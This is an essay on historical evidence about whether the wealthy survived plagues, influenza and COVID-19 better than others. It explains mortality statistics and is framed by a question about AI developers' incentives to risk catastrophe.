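# Wealth and Status as Predictors of Survival in Pandemics, Famines and Wars, and What They Imply for AI Insiders

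## How unequal death is measured

Some people argue that the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence will take care to avoid a catastrophe, because their founders, executives and large shareholders would die in it along with everyone else. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), by the research group AI Impacts, rejects the related argument that almost nobody would want to deploy a system that threatened humanity, on the grounds that the personal downside of running such a risk can be small next to the personal gain. Wealth would make no difference in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but if one killed a tenth of humanity, or half, the argument would depend partly on whether wealthy people could expect to survive. Plagues, influenza pandemics, famines and bombing provide some evidence on this, since all have struck populations that contained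 both rich and poor. That evidence is easy to misread, mostly because of a few measures and a few recurring faults in the data.

### The measures

A mortality gradient is a rise or fall in death rates from the richest or highest-ranking group to the poorest or lowest-ranking. Gradients exist in ordinary years. *The Income Gradient in Mortality during the Covid-19 Crisis* (Decoster, Minten and Spinnewijn, 2021) linked Belgian death records to tax records. It found that in the spring months of 2015 to 2019, men aged 40 to 64 in the poorest tenth by household income died at about 5.3 times the rate of those in the richest tenth.

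Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what would be expected in the same period without the disaster. Decoster and colleagues used Belgium's average deaths for March to May over the previous five years as the expected number, and found 8,195 excess deaths in March to May 2020. The health authorities counted 9,467 COVID-19 deaths. Counting excess deaths doesn't require diagnoses, so the method is more useful the older the disaster.

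A risk ratio divides one group's probability of death by another's, here the rich group's by everyone else's. If an epidemic kills 10% of a town's merchants and 20% of the other townspeople, the risk ratio is 0.5. (Many published studies divide the poor group's risk by the rich group's, which would give a ratio of 2 for the same town.) The ratio doesn't show how large the risks are. *What's the Risk*, a primer on medical statistics, describes two imaginary studies that both have a ratio of 2, one with risks of 0.2% and 0.1% and the other with risks of 90% and 45%.

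An odds ratio compares two groups' odds of death, which are the number who die divided by the number who survive. The odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11, for the merchants and 20 to 80, or 0.25, for the other townspeople. The odds ratio is therefore 0.44, compared with a risk ratio of 0.5.

Frailty is a person's higher risk of death compared with others of the same age, caused by earlier illness, hunger or hard labour. *Frailty or resilience?* (2024), a study of health inequality in medieval London, traces the term to the demographer James Vaupel and colleagues. *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death* (DeWitte, 2014) describes earlier work on skeletons from East Smithfield, a London cemetery for Black Death victims, which indicated that people already in poor health were more likely to die in the epidemic. Wealth can therefore protect someone long before a disaster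 begins, through better food and lighter work.

An area-level study compares districts rather than individuals, so it cannot show directly that rich people fared differently from poor people. If a poor borough loses more people per thousand than a rich one, the dead may still include better-off shopkeepers from the poor borough and servants from the rich one.

### From a relative advantage to a chance of dying

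A risk ratio becomes a forecast only when one adds the severity of the disaster. Let M be the share of the whole population that dies, s the elite's share of the population, and R the elite's risk ratio. Write d for the death rate of everyone outside the elite. The elite's rate is then Rd, and the deaths of the two groups have to add up to the total:

M = sRd + (1 − s)d

Solving for d gives M/(1 − s + sR), and multiplying by R gives the elite's own rate:

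elite death rate = RM / (1 − s + sR)

If a disaster kills 30% of the population, and an elite of 1% has a risk ratio of 0.5, meaning its members are half as likely to die as everyone else, then the elite's death rate is 0.15/0.995. About 15% of the elite still die, despite their lower relative risk.

When the elite is this small the bottom of the fraction stays close to 1, and the elite's death rate is very nearly R times M. For an elite of 1%, the formula gives these rates:

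| Share of everyone who dies | Elite death rate if R = 0.8 | If R = 0.5 | If R = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 24% | 15% | 6% |
| 60% | 48% | 30% | 12% |
| 90% | 72% | 45% | 18% |

The lower rows are somewhat doubtful because they assume that the risk ratio stays constant as the disaster gets worse, and there is no particular reason why it should. Decoster and colleagues point out that if total mortality changes while the ratio between two groups' chances of dying stays constant, the ratio between their chances of surviving must change. In the worked example, 85% of the elite and 70% of the rest survive, a survival ratio of about 1.2. If total deaths rise to 90% and the risk ratio stays at 0.5, 55% of the elite survives against about 10% of everyone else, a survival ratio of nearly 6. If the survival ratio stays at 1.2 instead, about 88% of the elite dies. The same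 evidence from a disaster that killed 30% therefore supports a forecast of either 45% or 88% elite deaths in a disaster that kills 90%, and arithmetic alone is not enough to choose between them.

### Odds ratios when death is common

Odds ratios are common in this literature because logistic regression, the usual method for analyzing whether people died or survived, produces them. Case-control studies have to use them. *What's the Risk* explains that these studies cannot report risk ratios because the researchers choose how many victims and how many unaffected people to include.

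Readers who mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of risks will overstate the gap between rich and poor when deaths are common. *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* (Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg, 2021) pooled 46 estimates from studies of the 1918 and 2009 pandemics and found an odds ratio of 1.4 for the lowest social group against the highest. If that ratio applied to deaths in a catastrophe that killed half of the poor, the odds of death would be 1 for the poor and 1/1.4, or 0.714, for the rich. The probability of death for the rich would be 0.714/1.714, or about 42%, so the poor would die at 1.2 times the rate of the rich, not 1.4 times. If only 1% of the poor died, the same odds ratio would imply that 0.72% of the rich died, and the ratio of risks would be 1.396, close to 1.4.

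A short identity explains the gap. With the poor on top in both ratios,

odds ratio = risk ratio × (share of the rich who survive ÷ share of the poor who survive)

When nearly everyone survives, the bracket is close to 1 and the two measures are nearly equal. *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* (2022) gives the general form of this relation and treats the odds ratio as an adequate approximation of relative risk when the outcome affects 10% of people or fewer. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity is at that limit, and a deadlier one exceeds it.

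The distortion also appears when researchers count survivors. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* describes a hypothetical drug trial in which 85% of treated patients and 70% of the others survive, the same figures as in the worked example above. The odds ratio for survival is 2.4, but treated patients are only 1.2 times as likely to survive as the others.

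### Who counts as rich

Few studies of past disasters measure wealth. Mamelund (2018), in *1918 pandemic morbidity*, lists the substitutes used in research on the 1918 influenza: borough of residence, occupational class, apartment size, literacy, home ownership and unemployment. The pooled figure of 1.4 mixes such substitutes, including damp housing in one New Zealand study. It also mixes odds ratios with relative risks, and infection with hospital admission and death. Mamelund and colleagues report large differences between the studies, so 1.4 can't be read as the poor's extra risk of dying.

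Even good income data are a limited guide to the very rich. In the tables of Decoster, Minten and Spinnewijn (2020), an earlier draft of the Belgian paper, a taxable household income of about €62,000 a year put a person over 65 at the threshold of the top tenth. That income supports a comfortable retirement but is very far from the wealth of a founder with a large shareholding. The tax records also leave out income from capital, which is what very rich people mostly live on. Illness can also make people poor. To limit this reverse causation, the Belgian paper ranks everyone by income three years before the deaths it counts.

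When researchers lack data on individuals' socioeconomic status, they use neighbourhood data instead, which is a weak guide. In *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*, which covers about 3.5 million Americans, having a high household income and living in a high-income area correlated at only 0.23 for census tracts (small districts) and 0.16 for counties. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual relationships from group data the ecological fallacy. The inference fails because many different patterns of individual deaths can produce the same district totals. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* credits W. S. Robinson with the first mathematical account of the fallacy.

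Measuring income by area is more of a problem in an epidemic because infection spreads locally. Decoster and colleagues found that the link between income and death among Belgians over 65 almost doubled in the spring of 2020 when they measured income by municipality, but grew by less than half when they measured it by household. The extra effect of living in a poor municipality disappeared once they accounted for the number of infections in each municipality.

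### Missing denominators, ages and families

Calculating a death rate requires a count of the living as well as the dead, and most surviving material on the Black Death does not provide both. In *Structures of Medieval Demography and the Demography of Historical Plague Studies*, Benedictow (2021) accepts only registrations of people in the same area shortly before and shortly after the epidemic. Spain, Italy, France and above all England have such records. The Near East and Central and Northern Europe have almost none, so historians there depend on chroniclers, whose figures vary wildly. Even if a chronicle names twenty dead lords, historians cannot calculate a death rate without knowing how many lords there were. Cemeteries have a related problem. *From Optimism to Opportunity* (2026), a review of research on ancient skeletons, explains that the frailest people of any given age are the most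 likely to die and enter the collection at that age, while their sturdier contemporaries enter it later, as older skeletons.

Failing to adjust for age can create a gradient in mortality by wealth or rank, or hide one. Decoster and colleagues found that among Belgians over 65, the slope of mortality against household income was about four times as steep when they did not adjust for age, because age is correlated with both income and death. In older records the error may well run the other way. Bishops and town councillors tended to reach office in middle age or later, so a disease that killed mainly the old would make high office look dangerous even if rank had no effect on survival.

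Noble family trees avoid some of these difficulties, since they give dates of birth and death for named people over many centuries. But a family that plague destroyed outright in 1349 left no descendants to compile its tree, so its dead are the least likely to appear in the data. Calderón-Bernal, Alburez-Gutierrez and Zagheni (2025), in *Analysing Biases in Genealogies Using Demographic Microsimulation*, study this problem using simulated populations in which they know every birth and death. They rebuild family trees backwards from people alive at the end, as a genealogist would, and compare the result with the full population. They also cite an earlier simulation in which men of surviving male lines lived longer on average, over the first four or five generations, than men of all lines together.

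Comparing such family trees with burial or manorial records for ordinary people will make the elite look safer than it was. Drawing both groups from the same trees would understate the advantage of rank, because the people counted as commoners in them were of higher status than most of the population. Stelter and Alburez-Gutierrez (2022), in *Representativeness is crucial for inferring demographic processes from online genealogies*, checked a large online collection against official life tables. In the German Empire of the 1870s, 30-year-old men in the collection could expect to live seven years longer than men of that age in the general population. Their life expectancy was close to that of university scholars.

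### Worse inequality, or more of the same

Suppose the poor die at twice the rate of the rich in a normal year, and a disaster doubles everyone's death rate. The poor then suffer twice as many extra deaths per person as the rich. The disaster has doubled the gap between the two death rates but left their ratio unchanged.

Among Belgian men over 65 living outside nursing homes, Decoster and colleagues estimated 326 excess deaths per 100,000 in the poorest tenth and 131 in the richest. The gap in total mortality between the two groups widened by a third, from 596 to 791 per 100,000, while the ratio of their death rates rose only from 1.8 to 1.9. Both measures are correct, but reporting only one can make the pandemic look either very unequal or hardly unequal at all.

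In Sweden, COVID-19 deaths were more unequal by education than other deaths among people aged 25 to 64, but hardly so among those 65 and older. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality in Sweden* (Norström and Ramstedt, 2024) compares people with the least and the most education. In the younger group, the least educated died of COVID-19 at 4.5 times the rate of the most educated, and of all other causes at 3.3 times the rate. In the older group, the ratios were 1.66 and 1.60. The 4.5 figure is based on few deaths, however, and the monthly ratio ranged from 0.9 to 21.

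The result also depends on how people are grouped. *Are we really all in this together?*, a second study of Belgium's first wave, also used records of individuals, but it sorted people by several social characteristics and split them by age and sex. Excess deaths followed no consistent social gradient, and in some age and sex groups they were larger in the higher classes.

Survival in a new disaster is easier to forecast when the disaster multiplies everyone's ordinary death rate by the same factor, because the rich group's risk ratio can be calculated beforehand from ordinary death rates. When a disaster worsens the gradient, the additional protection comes from something particular to that disaster, such as a job that people can do from home or a house outside the city, which may give no protection in the next one.

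## Plague: flight, prior health and the limits of both

Plague is an infection with the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*. Rat fleas pass it to people, and human fleas and lice probably helped spread the worst epidemics. Plague returned to Europe in 1347 after centuries of absence. Alfani, Bonetti and Fochesato (2023), in *Pandemics and socio-economic status*, estimate that the first wave, the Black Death, killed 35% to 60% of the people of Europe and the Mediterranean. Outbreaks continued into the eighteenth century. Doctors could not cure the disease, so wealth could help mainly by keeping people away from infection or by making them healthier, and so more likely to survive it.

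### Did the Black Death spare the powerful?

Albert, a monk and chronicler in Cologne, wrote that the Black Death made no distinction between nobles and commoners, or paupers and the powerful. Many modern writers have agreed. *The sex‐selective impact of the Black Death and recurring plagues* notes that some call the first wave a "universal killer", probably because so many people died, but that research on outbreaks from the fifteenth century onwards has found that plague struck the poor more often.

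English records allow a rough test. When a tenant-in-chief (someone who held land directly from the king) died, royal officials held an inquiry, called an inquisition post mortem, to establish what that person had held and who should inherit it. In the 1940s the American medievalist Josiah Cox Russell used these inquiries to follow landholders through the epidemic. Historians often give a death rate of 23.6% for tenants-in-chief, based on his work, though some writers take 27% from the same material.

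Estimates of mortality among parish clergy are usually 40% to 45%. They come from bishops' registers, in which clerks noted each new priest's appointment and often why the parish had fallen vacant. Estimates for the whole population vary much more and rest largely on manorial records, which list the deaths of tenants on particular estates. *Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London* (Godde, DeWitte and colleagues, 2025) cites a range of 30% to 60% for affected populations in England. Dividing the tenants-in-chief's death rate of 23.6% by those two limits gives them a risk ratio of about 0.4 to 0.8.

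Russell estimated the national toll from the landholders' losses and so arrived at a low figure. Ole Benedictow, who believes that about 60% of Europe's population died, objects that tenants-in-chief were a tiny and very wealthy group. They lived in stone houses, which kept out rats better than ordinary cottages did, and they could move between estates. The inquiries also mostly concern adult men. Benedictow is defending a high national toll, but his objection implies that great wealth protected people. If he is right about both the toll and the protection, the lords' risk ratio was about 0.4.

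The clergy fit this pattern less easily. A priest with his own parish had a secure income and usually a better house than his parishioners, yet priests seem to have died at something like the average rate. They had to visit the dying, and few of them were young. Their death rate is inferred from vacancies, which is imperfect because a priest who held two parishes left two vacancies when he died, and some vacancies followed a resignation. Still, the dates suggest plague. Several parishes within ten kilometres of Warboys, a village in Huntingdonshire, lost their priests between late May and early August 1349, and the abbot of nearby Ramsey died in mid-June. *Medieval records reveal how long Black Death survivors needed to recover* (2026) cautions that none of these deaths can be attributed to plague with certainty.

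### Noble deaths across Europe

Neil Cummins, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, has studied the question using noble family trees digitised by the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. His sample covers 115,650 people who were born between 800 and 1800 and died after the age of 20. About 84,000 of them are relatives without a title, and the rest range from knights to emperors.

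Cummins measures crises with a simple index. He divides the deaths in each year by the average annual number in the five years before and the five years after:

mortality index = deaths in the year ÷ average annual deaths in the surrounding years

A value of 1 means an ordinary year, and 2 means twice the usual number of deaths. No year in the thirteenth century exceeds 2, but eight years exceed 2 after plague arrives: 1349, 1361, 1369, 1415, 1513, 1563, 1603 and 1625. All match known plague outbreaks except 1415, the year of the battle of Agincourt, although 1513 was also the year of the battle of Flodden. Cummins concludes that plague raised noble deaths to between one and a half and two times their normal level. By comparison, burials in Siena reached almost 30 times normal in the plague year of 1363, and burials in London reached five to six times normal in its great plagues.

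The contrast is probably too strong. Cummins calls his result a lower bound because pedigrees tend to leave out extinct families. The index also averages over all of Europe, which plague took years to cross. Suppose that 3% of adult nobles die in a normal year and that plague kills a further 30% in the places it reaches. Deaths there rise to 11 times normal. If only a tenth of the nobles in the sample live in those places that year, and the rest die at the normal rate, the index for the whole sample is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, or 2.0. The index could therefore double across Europe even if plague killed nearly a third of the nobles where it was active.

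Two smaller features of the method also make the 1349 peak in deaths look smaller than it was. The average for the surrounding years includes 1348 and 1350, when plague was also killing people, so the baseline is too high. Some of the pedigrees also date a death only to within a few years, which spreads deaths from the peak across neighbouring years.

If most of the 23.6% of English tenants-in-chief who died did so in 1349, and about 3% would have died in an ordinary year, their index for 1349 would have been around seven, far above the European figure of about two. So we can't use the family trees to estimate how likely a noble was to die when plague reached the district. They are better evidence that nobles as a class never suffered a collapse in a single year.

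Within the nobility, rank seems to have made little difference. Cummins compared people who died between June and September of a plague year with those who died at other times, and found no consistent effect of title. This makes sense if nobles of every rank could afford to leave an infected town and none could buy a cure. The odds of dying in a plague summer were somewhat higher for noble women than for noble men, by a factor of at least 1.16, and higher for older nobles than for younger ones.

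### Health before the epidemic

Skeletons let researchers study prior health separately from flight. Hunger or illness in childhood can interrupt tooth growth, leaving a groove in the enamel, and can also limit adult height. If plague killed at random, these signs should be about as common among its victims as in the population they came from, but they should be more common among victims if plague was more likely to kill people who were already weak.

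In 2008 Sharon DeWitte and James Wood compared Black Death victims from East Smithfield with skeletons from ordinary cemeteries in two Danish towns. They found that the Black Death was more likely to kill people who were already frail, though frailty probably mattered less than it did for ordinary causes of death. In 2012 DeWitte and Gail Hughes-Morey found that short people were at higher risk. *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death* adds that older adults were more likely to die than younger ones, and that poor health raised the risk at every age.

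If the poor were frailer on average, a plague that was less selective of the frail than everyday disease would have made the relative gap in death rates between rich and poor narrower than in a normal year, even while it killed more of the poor.

Godde and colleagues studied the next outbreak, in 1361, which killed an estimated 10% to 30% of affected populations. They compared 105 of its victims with 3,295 Londoners who died of causes other than plague or famine. Enamel defects appeared in 78% of the plague victims and 50% of the others. Bone chemistry also suggests that the plague victims had eaten less animal protein over the preceding years. But pitting in the roof of the eye socket, another sign of early ill health, was less common among them (30% against 39%). Many skeletons were incomplete, and the team used an algorithm to fill in missing values. The team had measured dietary chemistry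 for only 382 of 5,405 people.

Childhood malnutrition appears to have affected survival differently before and after age 30. DeWitte, Beaumont and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood nutritional stress and later-life health outcomes in medieval England*, cut teeth from 275 medieval people into thin slices. Each slice formed at a known age, and a starving body breaks down its own muscle and fat, which changes the balance of nitrogen and carbon isotopes in the tooth. Among people who died before 30, those who had gone hungry as children lived slightly longer, to an average of 22.3 years against 20.1 for the rest. Among people who reached 30, those who had gone hungry died earlier, at an average age of 39.9 against 45.9.

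The subgroup from around the time of the Black Death, most of whom came from plague burials, showed a similar reversal. Under the age of 30, people whose teeth showed signs of malnutrition had 0.61 times the hazard of death (the risk of dying at a given age) of those without. From 30 onwards they had about twice the hazard, but with so few people that the true figure could lie between 0.8 and 5.2. DeWitte and colleagues warn that some children may have starved before the signs could form in their teeth, which would make the malnourished group look hardier than it was. They also divided the sample at 30 after seeing the survival curves cross there. They found no significant difference when they analysed all ages together.

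Other evidence on frailty is mixed. *A Heavy Issue*, a study of body size in London, found that people who died in the Black Death were shorter and lighter than those who died in other periods. It suggests that plague may have been more likely to kill people who had suffered earlier in life, or that its victims may simply have been typical of a population that had grown up with famine. By contrast, *To Be Frail or Not to Be Frail* reports that researchers studying skeletons from a plague hospital at Imola, Italy, found the healthiest individuals only among the plague victims and concluded that the disease hadn't killed only the frail.

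The skeletal evidence supports a modest protective effect from good health, which rich people were more likely to have. It doesn't measure wealth directly, because a merchant's son could go hungry in a famine and a labourer could grow tall, and it doesn't give a risk ratio for the rich.

### Twenty-two survivors at Warboys

A list of sick tenants from the manor of Warboys, on a scrap of parchment in the British Library, comes closer to linking property with survival. The tenants owed labour to Ramsey Abbey, which owned the manor, but could miss up to a year and a day of work if they fell ill, so the abbey's officials kept careful lists of the sick. A. T. Brown, Grace Owen and Barney Sloane found that 22 tenants fell ill over thirteen weeks in the summer of 1349, when two or three would have been usual. The officials didn't record the disease, but plague was in the district at the time.

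The accounts record no deaths from the illness among the 22, and at least 14 appear in later records. Most were back at work within a month. John Flemyng missed three weeks and remained in the village records until 1392.

Tenants with larger holdings are over-represented on the list. Brown and Owen, in *What a list of Black Death survivors reveals*, suggest that higher living standards may have helped them recover, perhaps by protecting them from secondary infections. *Medieval records reveal how long Black Death survivors needed to recover* gives other possible explanations. Larger holders owed more labour, so officials may have watched their absences more closely. Larger holders may also have lived nearer to livestock and been exposed to more infected fleas. Poorer tenants may have died before anyone needed to record an absence. The number of small holdings owing labour fell more sharply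 after the outbreak than the number of large ones, which supports this last explanation.

A list of people who recovered can't show whether larger holders were more likely to survive without a matching count of deaths by size of holding. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 of the survivors had large holdings and 7 had small ones. If 15 other large holders and 21 other small holders fell ill and died, half of the sick large holders survived and only a quarter of the small ones. If the deaths were instead 45 and 7, those survival rates would be reversed. Brown, Owen and Sloane regard the sample as too small to establish a link between wealth and survival, and the sample also leaves out everyone in the village who owed no labour.

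### London's rich parishes

In London, at least, the advantage of wealthy districts is much easier to see by the seventeenth century. Cummins, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2013), in *Living Standards and Plague in London, 1560–1665*, used records of about 920,000 burials and 630,000 baptisms in 117 of the city's 130 parishes. For each great plague, they compared burials with the median of the previous five years. The plagues of 1563, 1603, 1625 and 1665 each killed roughly a fifth of the population, but the losses shifted outwards from the centre over time.

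| Plague year | Rich parishes inside the walls | Poor parishes inside the walls | Parishes just outside the walls | Outer parishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1563 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 1593 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 1603 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| 1625 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 1636 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1665 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |

*Burials as a multiple of the normal number*

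Cummins and colleagues sorted the parishes by their share of substantial households in 1638, so the figure of 7.7 for 1563 doesn't mean that rich Londoners fared worst that year. Tax returns show that in 1582 well-off families were spread more evenly across the city. They gathered in the centre over the next half-century. Part of the change in the table comes from rich people moving into the central parishes, and perhaps a smaller part from any change in how well wealth protected them.

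The table also leaves out differences in normal death rates between parishes. Between 1560 and 1624, about 47 children died for every 100 baptisms in the rich central parishes, compared with 66 outside the walls, so the rich parishes were probably healthier to begin with. If normal death rates had been equal, the multiples for 1665 would give the rich centre a risk ratio of 3.3/6.8, or 0.49, against the parishes just outside the walls. A lower normal rate in the centre would make the ratio lower still. These rates are for whole districts, not for rich people alone.

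### Testing flight

Flight is the obvious explanation for the low figures in the centre, and London's plagues spread slowly enough for people to leave. In 1563, 1603 and 1625, deaths first rose in the poor northern suburbs of Cripplegate and Shoreditch. They rose six to eight weeks later in the other suburbs and about 14 weeks later inside the walls. In a later article for CEPR, a research network for economists, Cummins, Kelly and Ó Gráda estimate that plague deaths grew by about 50% a week, whereas COVID-19 outbreaks grew by about 33% a day. A family with a country house and an income from rents could see the danger coming and leave. According to the same article, everyone except the very rich had to work as usual or starve. Cummins also notes that no member of the English royal family died of plague after 1500.

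Flight lowers the number of burials in a parish even if it does nothing for the people who stay. If half the residents leave and the others die at six times the normal rate, the parish buries only three times the usual number. For flight alone to explain the gap between 3.3 and 6.8 in 1665, about 51% of the people in the rich parishes would have had to be away.

Baptisms offer a way to test this, because a family that had left the city would normally baptise its baby elsewhere. Cummins, Kelly and Ó Gráda found that births in the rich parishes fell during plagues, which shows that some of the wealthy had left. But they attribute most of the decline in burials to lower death rates among those who stayed. Their test probably overstates flight, if anything, because recorded baptisms also fall when plague kills pregnant women or disrupts the keeping of registers. It also misses unmarried servants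 who might have stayed to guard a house, since they rarely appear as parents in a baptism register.

Something other than absence must therefore have protected the centre. Cummins and colleagues suggest that brick houses may have kept out rats, as stone houses seem to have done in the richer parishes of Freiberg, Saxony, during the plague of 1613. Living apart from the poor would have reduced contact with infected lice and fleas. Cleanliness may have helped too, though wealth did not guarantee it. Samuel Pepys, a well-paid naval official, recorded finding more than 20 lice on himself in January 1669.

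Children's burials in the rich central parishes fell further, from 7.0 times normal in 1563 to 1.8 times in 1665. In the poor parishes inside the walls, they fell from 4.6 to 3.3 times normal. This would fit with families sending their children away first, but clerks recorded fewer burials as children's when deaths mounted, so the figure for 1665 is probably too low.

London's burial and baptism registers don't record what happened to people who left the city. A merchant who fled to Essex and died there in August is missing from them, as is one who fled and survived. The London evidence makes it likely that flight protected those who could afford it, since the disease moved slowly and much of the country remained uninfected, but it isn't enough to measure how much flight reduced their risk.

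### The dead at Basel

A plague cemetery in Basel has recently led to a much more confident claim about class. Archaeologists excavated four graves holding 15 people in the garden of a former monastery beside the city hospital. At least five of the bodies contained *Yersinia pestis* DNA, and a tobacco pipe with a maker's stamp links the graves to Switzerland's last recorded plague, in the late 1660s. The average age at death was 17.7 years. Many of the dead had worn joints and other damage that suggests hard labour from an early age.

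*No great equaliser* (2026), a summary of the research by the archaeology journal *Antiquity*, concludes that working youths from the lower classes were the most likely to die. Laura Rindlisbacher, who led the study, offers the plausible explanation that people who can't afford to stop working will keep working even when it exposes them to a deadly disease. The Warboys tenants, with their year and a day of sick leave, were unusually well protected from that pressure.

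Fifteen skeletons beside a hospital can't support that conclusion, however. Wealthy families generally nursed their sick at home and buried them elsewhere, so a hospital burial ground would hold mostly poorer people whether or not the rich died of plague at a lower rate. The hospital also admitted only citizens of the city and its territory, or people whose employers would pay, which may have kept out some of the very poorest. Basel also had other plague cemeteries. Without a count of the living in each class, nobody can say whether young labourers were over-represented in these graves or simply numerous in the city.

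The same problem affects their ages. Alfani and colleagues point out that earlier studies of plague mistook the large number of young victims for a high risk among the young, when young people were simply a large part of the population. The town physician Felix Platter recorded both deaths and recoveries in an earlier outbreak in Basel, in 1610–11. In the suburbs, about 72% of the sick under the age of 20 died, compared with 54% of adults. His records are therefore better evidence than the graves that the young were at higher risk, though they don't establish a difference by class.

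### Carmagnola, 1630

Records from Carmagnola, a town of about 7,600 people near Turin, link individuals to their households and taxes. Plague entered northern Italy with German and French armies in late 1629 and killed 30% to 35% of the region's population. In Carmagnola it killed 1,885 people, a rate that Alfani and colleagues give as 244 per 1,000.

By the start of January 1630, Carmagnola had appointed two health officials, who posted armed guards and turned away travellers from infected places. Plague still arrived in April, possibly with the Duke of Savoy's troops. In early July the authorities placed the town under a ban, after which its citizens would have had trouble entering any town with similar guards. Such measures make flight much less useful to anyone who delays, however rich they are.

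When officials in Carmagnola found an infected person, they were supposed to send the whole household to the *lazzaretto*, an isolation hospital made up of a convent and wooden huts outside the walls. It admitted 1,583 people, of whom 443, or 28%, died. That was a low death rate for the period; at Florence's isolation hospital, about 55% died in the same epidemic. Carmagnola's hospital had enough space, gave everyone food and clean water, and admitted many people who were still healthy.

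Alfani and colleagues suspected that richer families had tried to stay out of the hospital. To test this, they modelled hospital admissions as if everyone had followed the rule. If each person has a probability p of bringing the infection into a household, a household of n people stays uninfected with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so larger households are more likely to be admitted. Setting p at 0.075 reproduced the share of households admitted fairly well, except among the poorest, many of whom lived alone and died at home.

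Fewer people arrived from each household than the model predicts. In the less crowded districts, it predicts an average of 6.5 people from each wealthy household that entered, but only 3.0 can be found in the records. For the poorest households, it predicts 4.3, and 2.5 can be found. Inside the walls and in the two districts grouped with that area, rich and poor households both fell short by about a third, so the case for special treatment is weaker there.

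In those same central districts, an average of 18.6 days passed between a wealthy household's first and last admissions, against 3.9 days for the poorest households. Alfani and colleagues infer that rich families used their influence to keep some members at home, and that these people arrived late and already very ill, though no document describes the practice. In the other districts, the gap was slightly longer for labourers' families (10.3 days) than for the rich (9.6 days), which influence can't easily explain.

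The survival figures appear to turn the usual gradient upside down. Among inmates who caught plague, before or after they entered, the results by tax class were:

| Tax class | Infected inmates | Died | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three richest classes | 99 | 66 | 67% |
| Small landowners and most artisans | 89 | 52 | 58% |
| Labourers and lesser artisans | 199 | 126 | 63% |
| Too poor to pay tax | 34 | 15 | 44% |

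The result for the poorest is based on 34 people. After adjusting for age, sex and condition on arrival, Alfani and colleagues estimate that the poorest had about 2.2 times the labourers' odds of survival, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1 to 4.8. This is borderline evidence that the poorest did better in the hospital than labourers. There is very little evidence that the rich did worse than labourers, since chance could easily have produced that difference.

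Those counts are partly inferred, because the hospital's records don't say who was ill on arrival. The researchers judged this from how long each person stayed and whether they died. They could match only 677 of the 1,583 inmates to the tax and household data, and 39% of the matched group died, compared with 28% of all inmates. The published data leave out people who survived the plague without entering the hospital, so they can't be used to calculate a death rate for each class across the whole town.

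If the poorest did survive better, decent care is a likely reason. Many of them probably ate more regularly and had more room in the hospital than at home, and entered promptly because officials regarded the poor as likely to spread disease. But these patients were the poor whom the town considered worthy of help. Italian towns expelled beggars at the first sign of plague, and Alfani and colleagues think the beggars probably died in large numbers outside.

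Other evidence from the same epidemic also shows that rank gave little protection. An earlier study of Nonantola, another northern Italian town, found no significant difference in deaths between households with a titled head and other households, although so broad a division could have hidden one. Many city councillors across northern Italy died in office. In January, Carmagnola appointed its two richest citizens, Ottavio Maghino and Francesco Albertino, as its health officials. Maghino organised the town's defences and died of plague, as did his wife and two of their servants. Mario Abrate, the historian who first assembled Carmagnola's records, wrote that plague had struck the rich and powerful blindly, but acknowledged that he meant those who had not fled.

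## Influenza and COVID-19: crowding, work, health and medical care

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people. It raised death rates most among adults aged 20 to 40, whom ordinary influenza seldom kills. Many observers thought it struck at random, partly because kings and presidents caught it too (Mamelund 2004, *An egalitarian disease?*). People said much the same about COVID-19 in early 2020. Studies of individuals in both pandemics have mostly found that poorer people were more likely to die, though the gap was often moderate and in some places and periods it disappeared or reversed.

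Someone who dies of influenza has first met the virus, then fallen ill and then failed to recover. Money can help at each of these steps, and treatment or a vaccine can help at the later ones. The rich group's overall risk ratio is the product of its ratios at each step:

risk ratio for death = ratio for exposure × ratio for illness once exposed × ratio for death once ill

Small advantages therefore add up. A group with a ratio of 0.8 at all three steps has an overall risk ratio of 0.51.

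The broadest summary of the influenza evidence is still the review by Mamelund and colleagues, which combines infection and death in a pooled odds ratio of 1.4 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.7). This is good evidence that poorer people usually fared worse. But only seven of the review's 46 estimates, which come from 35 studies, are for 1918, and the other 39 are for the much milder swine flu of 2009. The true odds ratio behind any one study has only a 50% chance of lying between 1.1 and 1.9. The review covers nine studies of 1918. Three found no link with social status, and the other six could not adjust for earlier illness.

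### Crowded homes and exposed jobs

Mamelund's study of Kristiania (now Oslo) linked individual deaths to homes by matching death certificates to the censuses of February 1918 and February 1919 in two parts of the city. Frogner, in the west, was rich. It had about one person per room, and more than half its people had a bathroom. Grønland-Wexels, in the east, was mostly working class, with more than two people per room and hardly any bathrooms. Housing was so short during the war that some families in the east lived in basements, garden pavilions and hen houses. Influenza and its complications killed 81 of Frogner's roughly 18,000 people (about 4.5 per thousand) and 169 of the roughly 23,000 in Grønland-Wexels (about 7.3 per thousand).

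After adjusting for age, sex and marital status, Mamelund found that the white-collar middle class had 0.70 times the hazard of death of manual workers, and the "bourgeois" class had 0.66 times. The middle class included shop assistants and police constables, while the bourgeois class included company directors, professors and senior officials. The difference between 0.70 and 0.66 could be due to chance, so most of the protection seems to have come with an ordinary middle-class life, with little detectable benefit from being richer.

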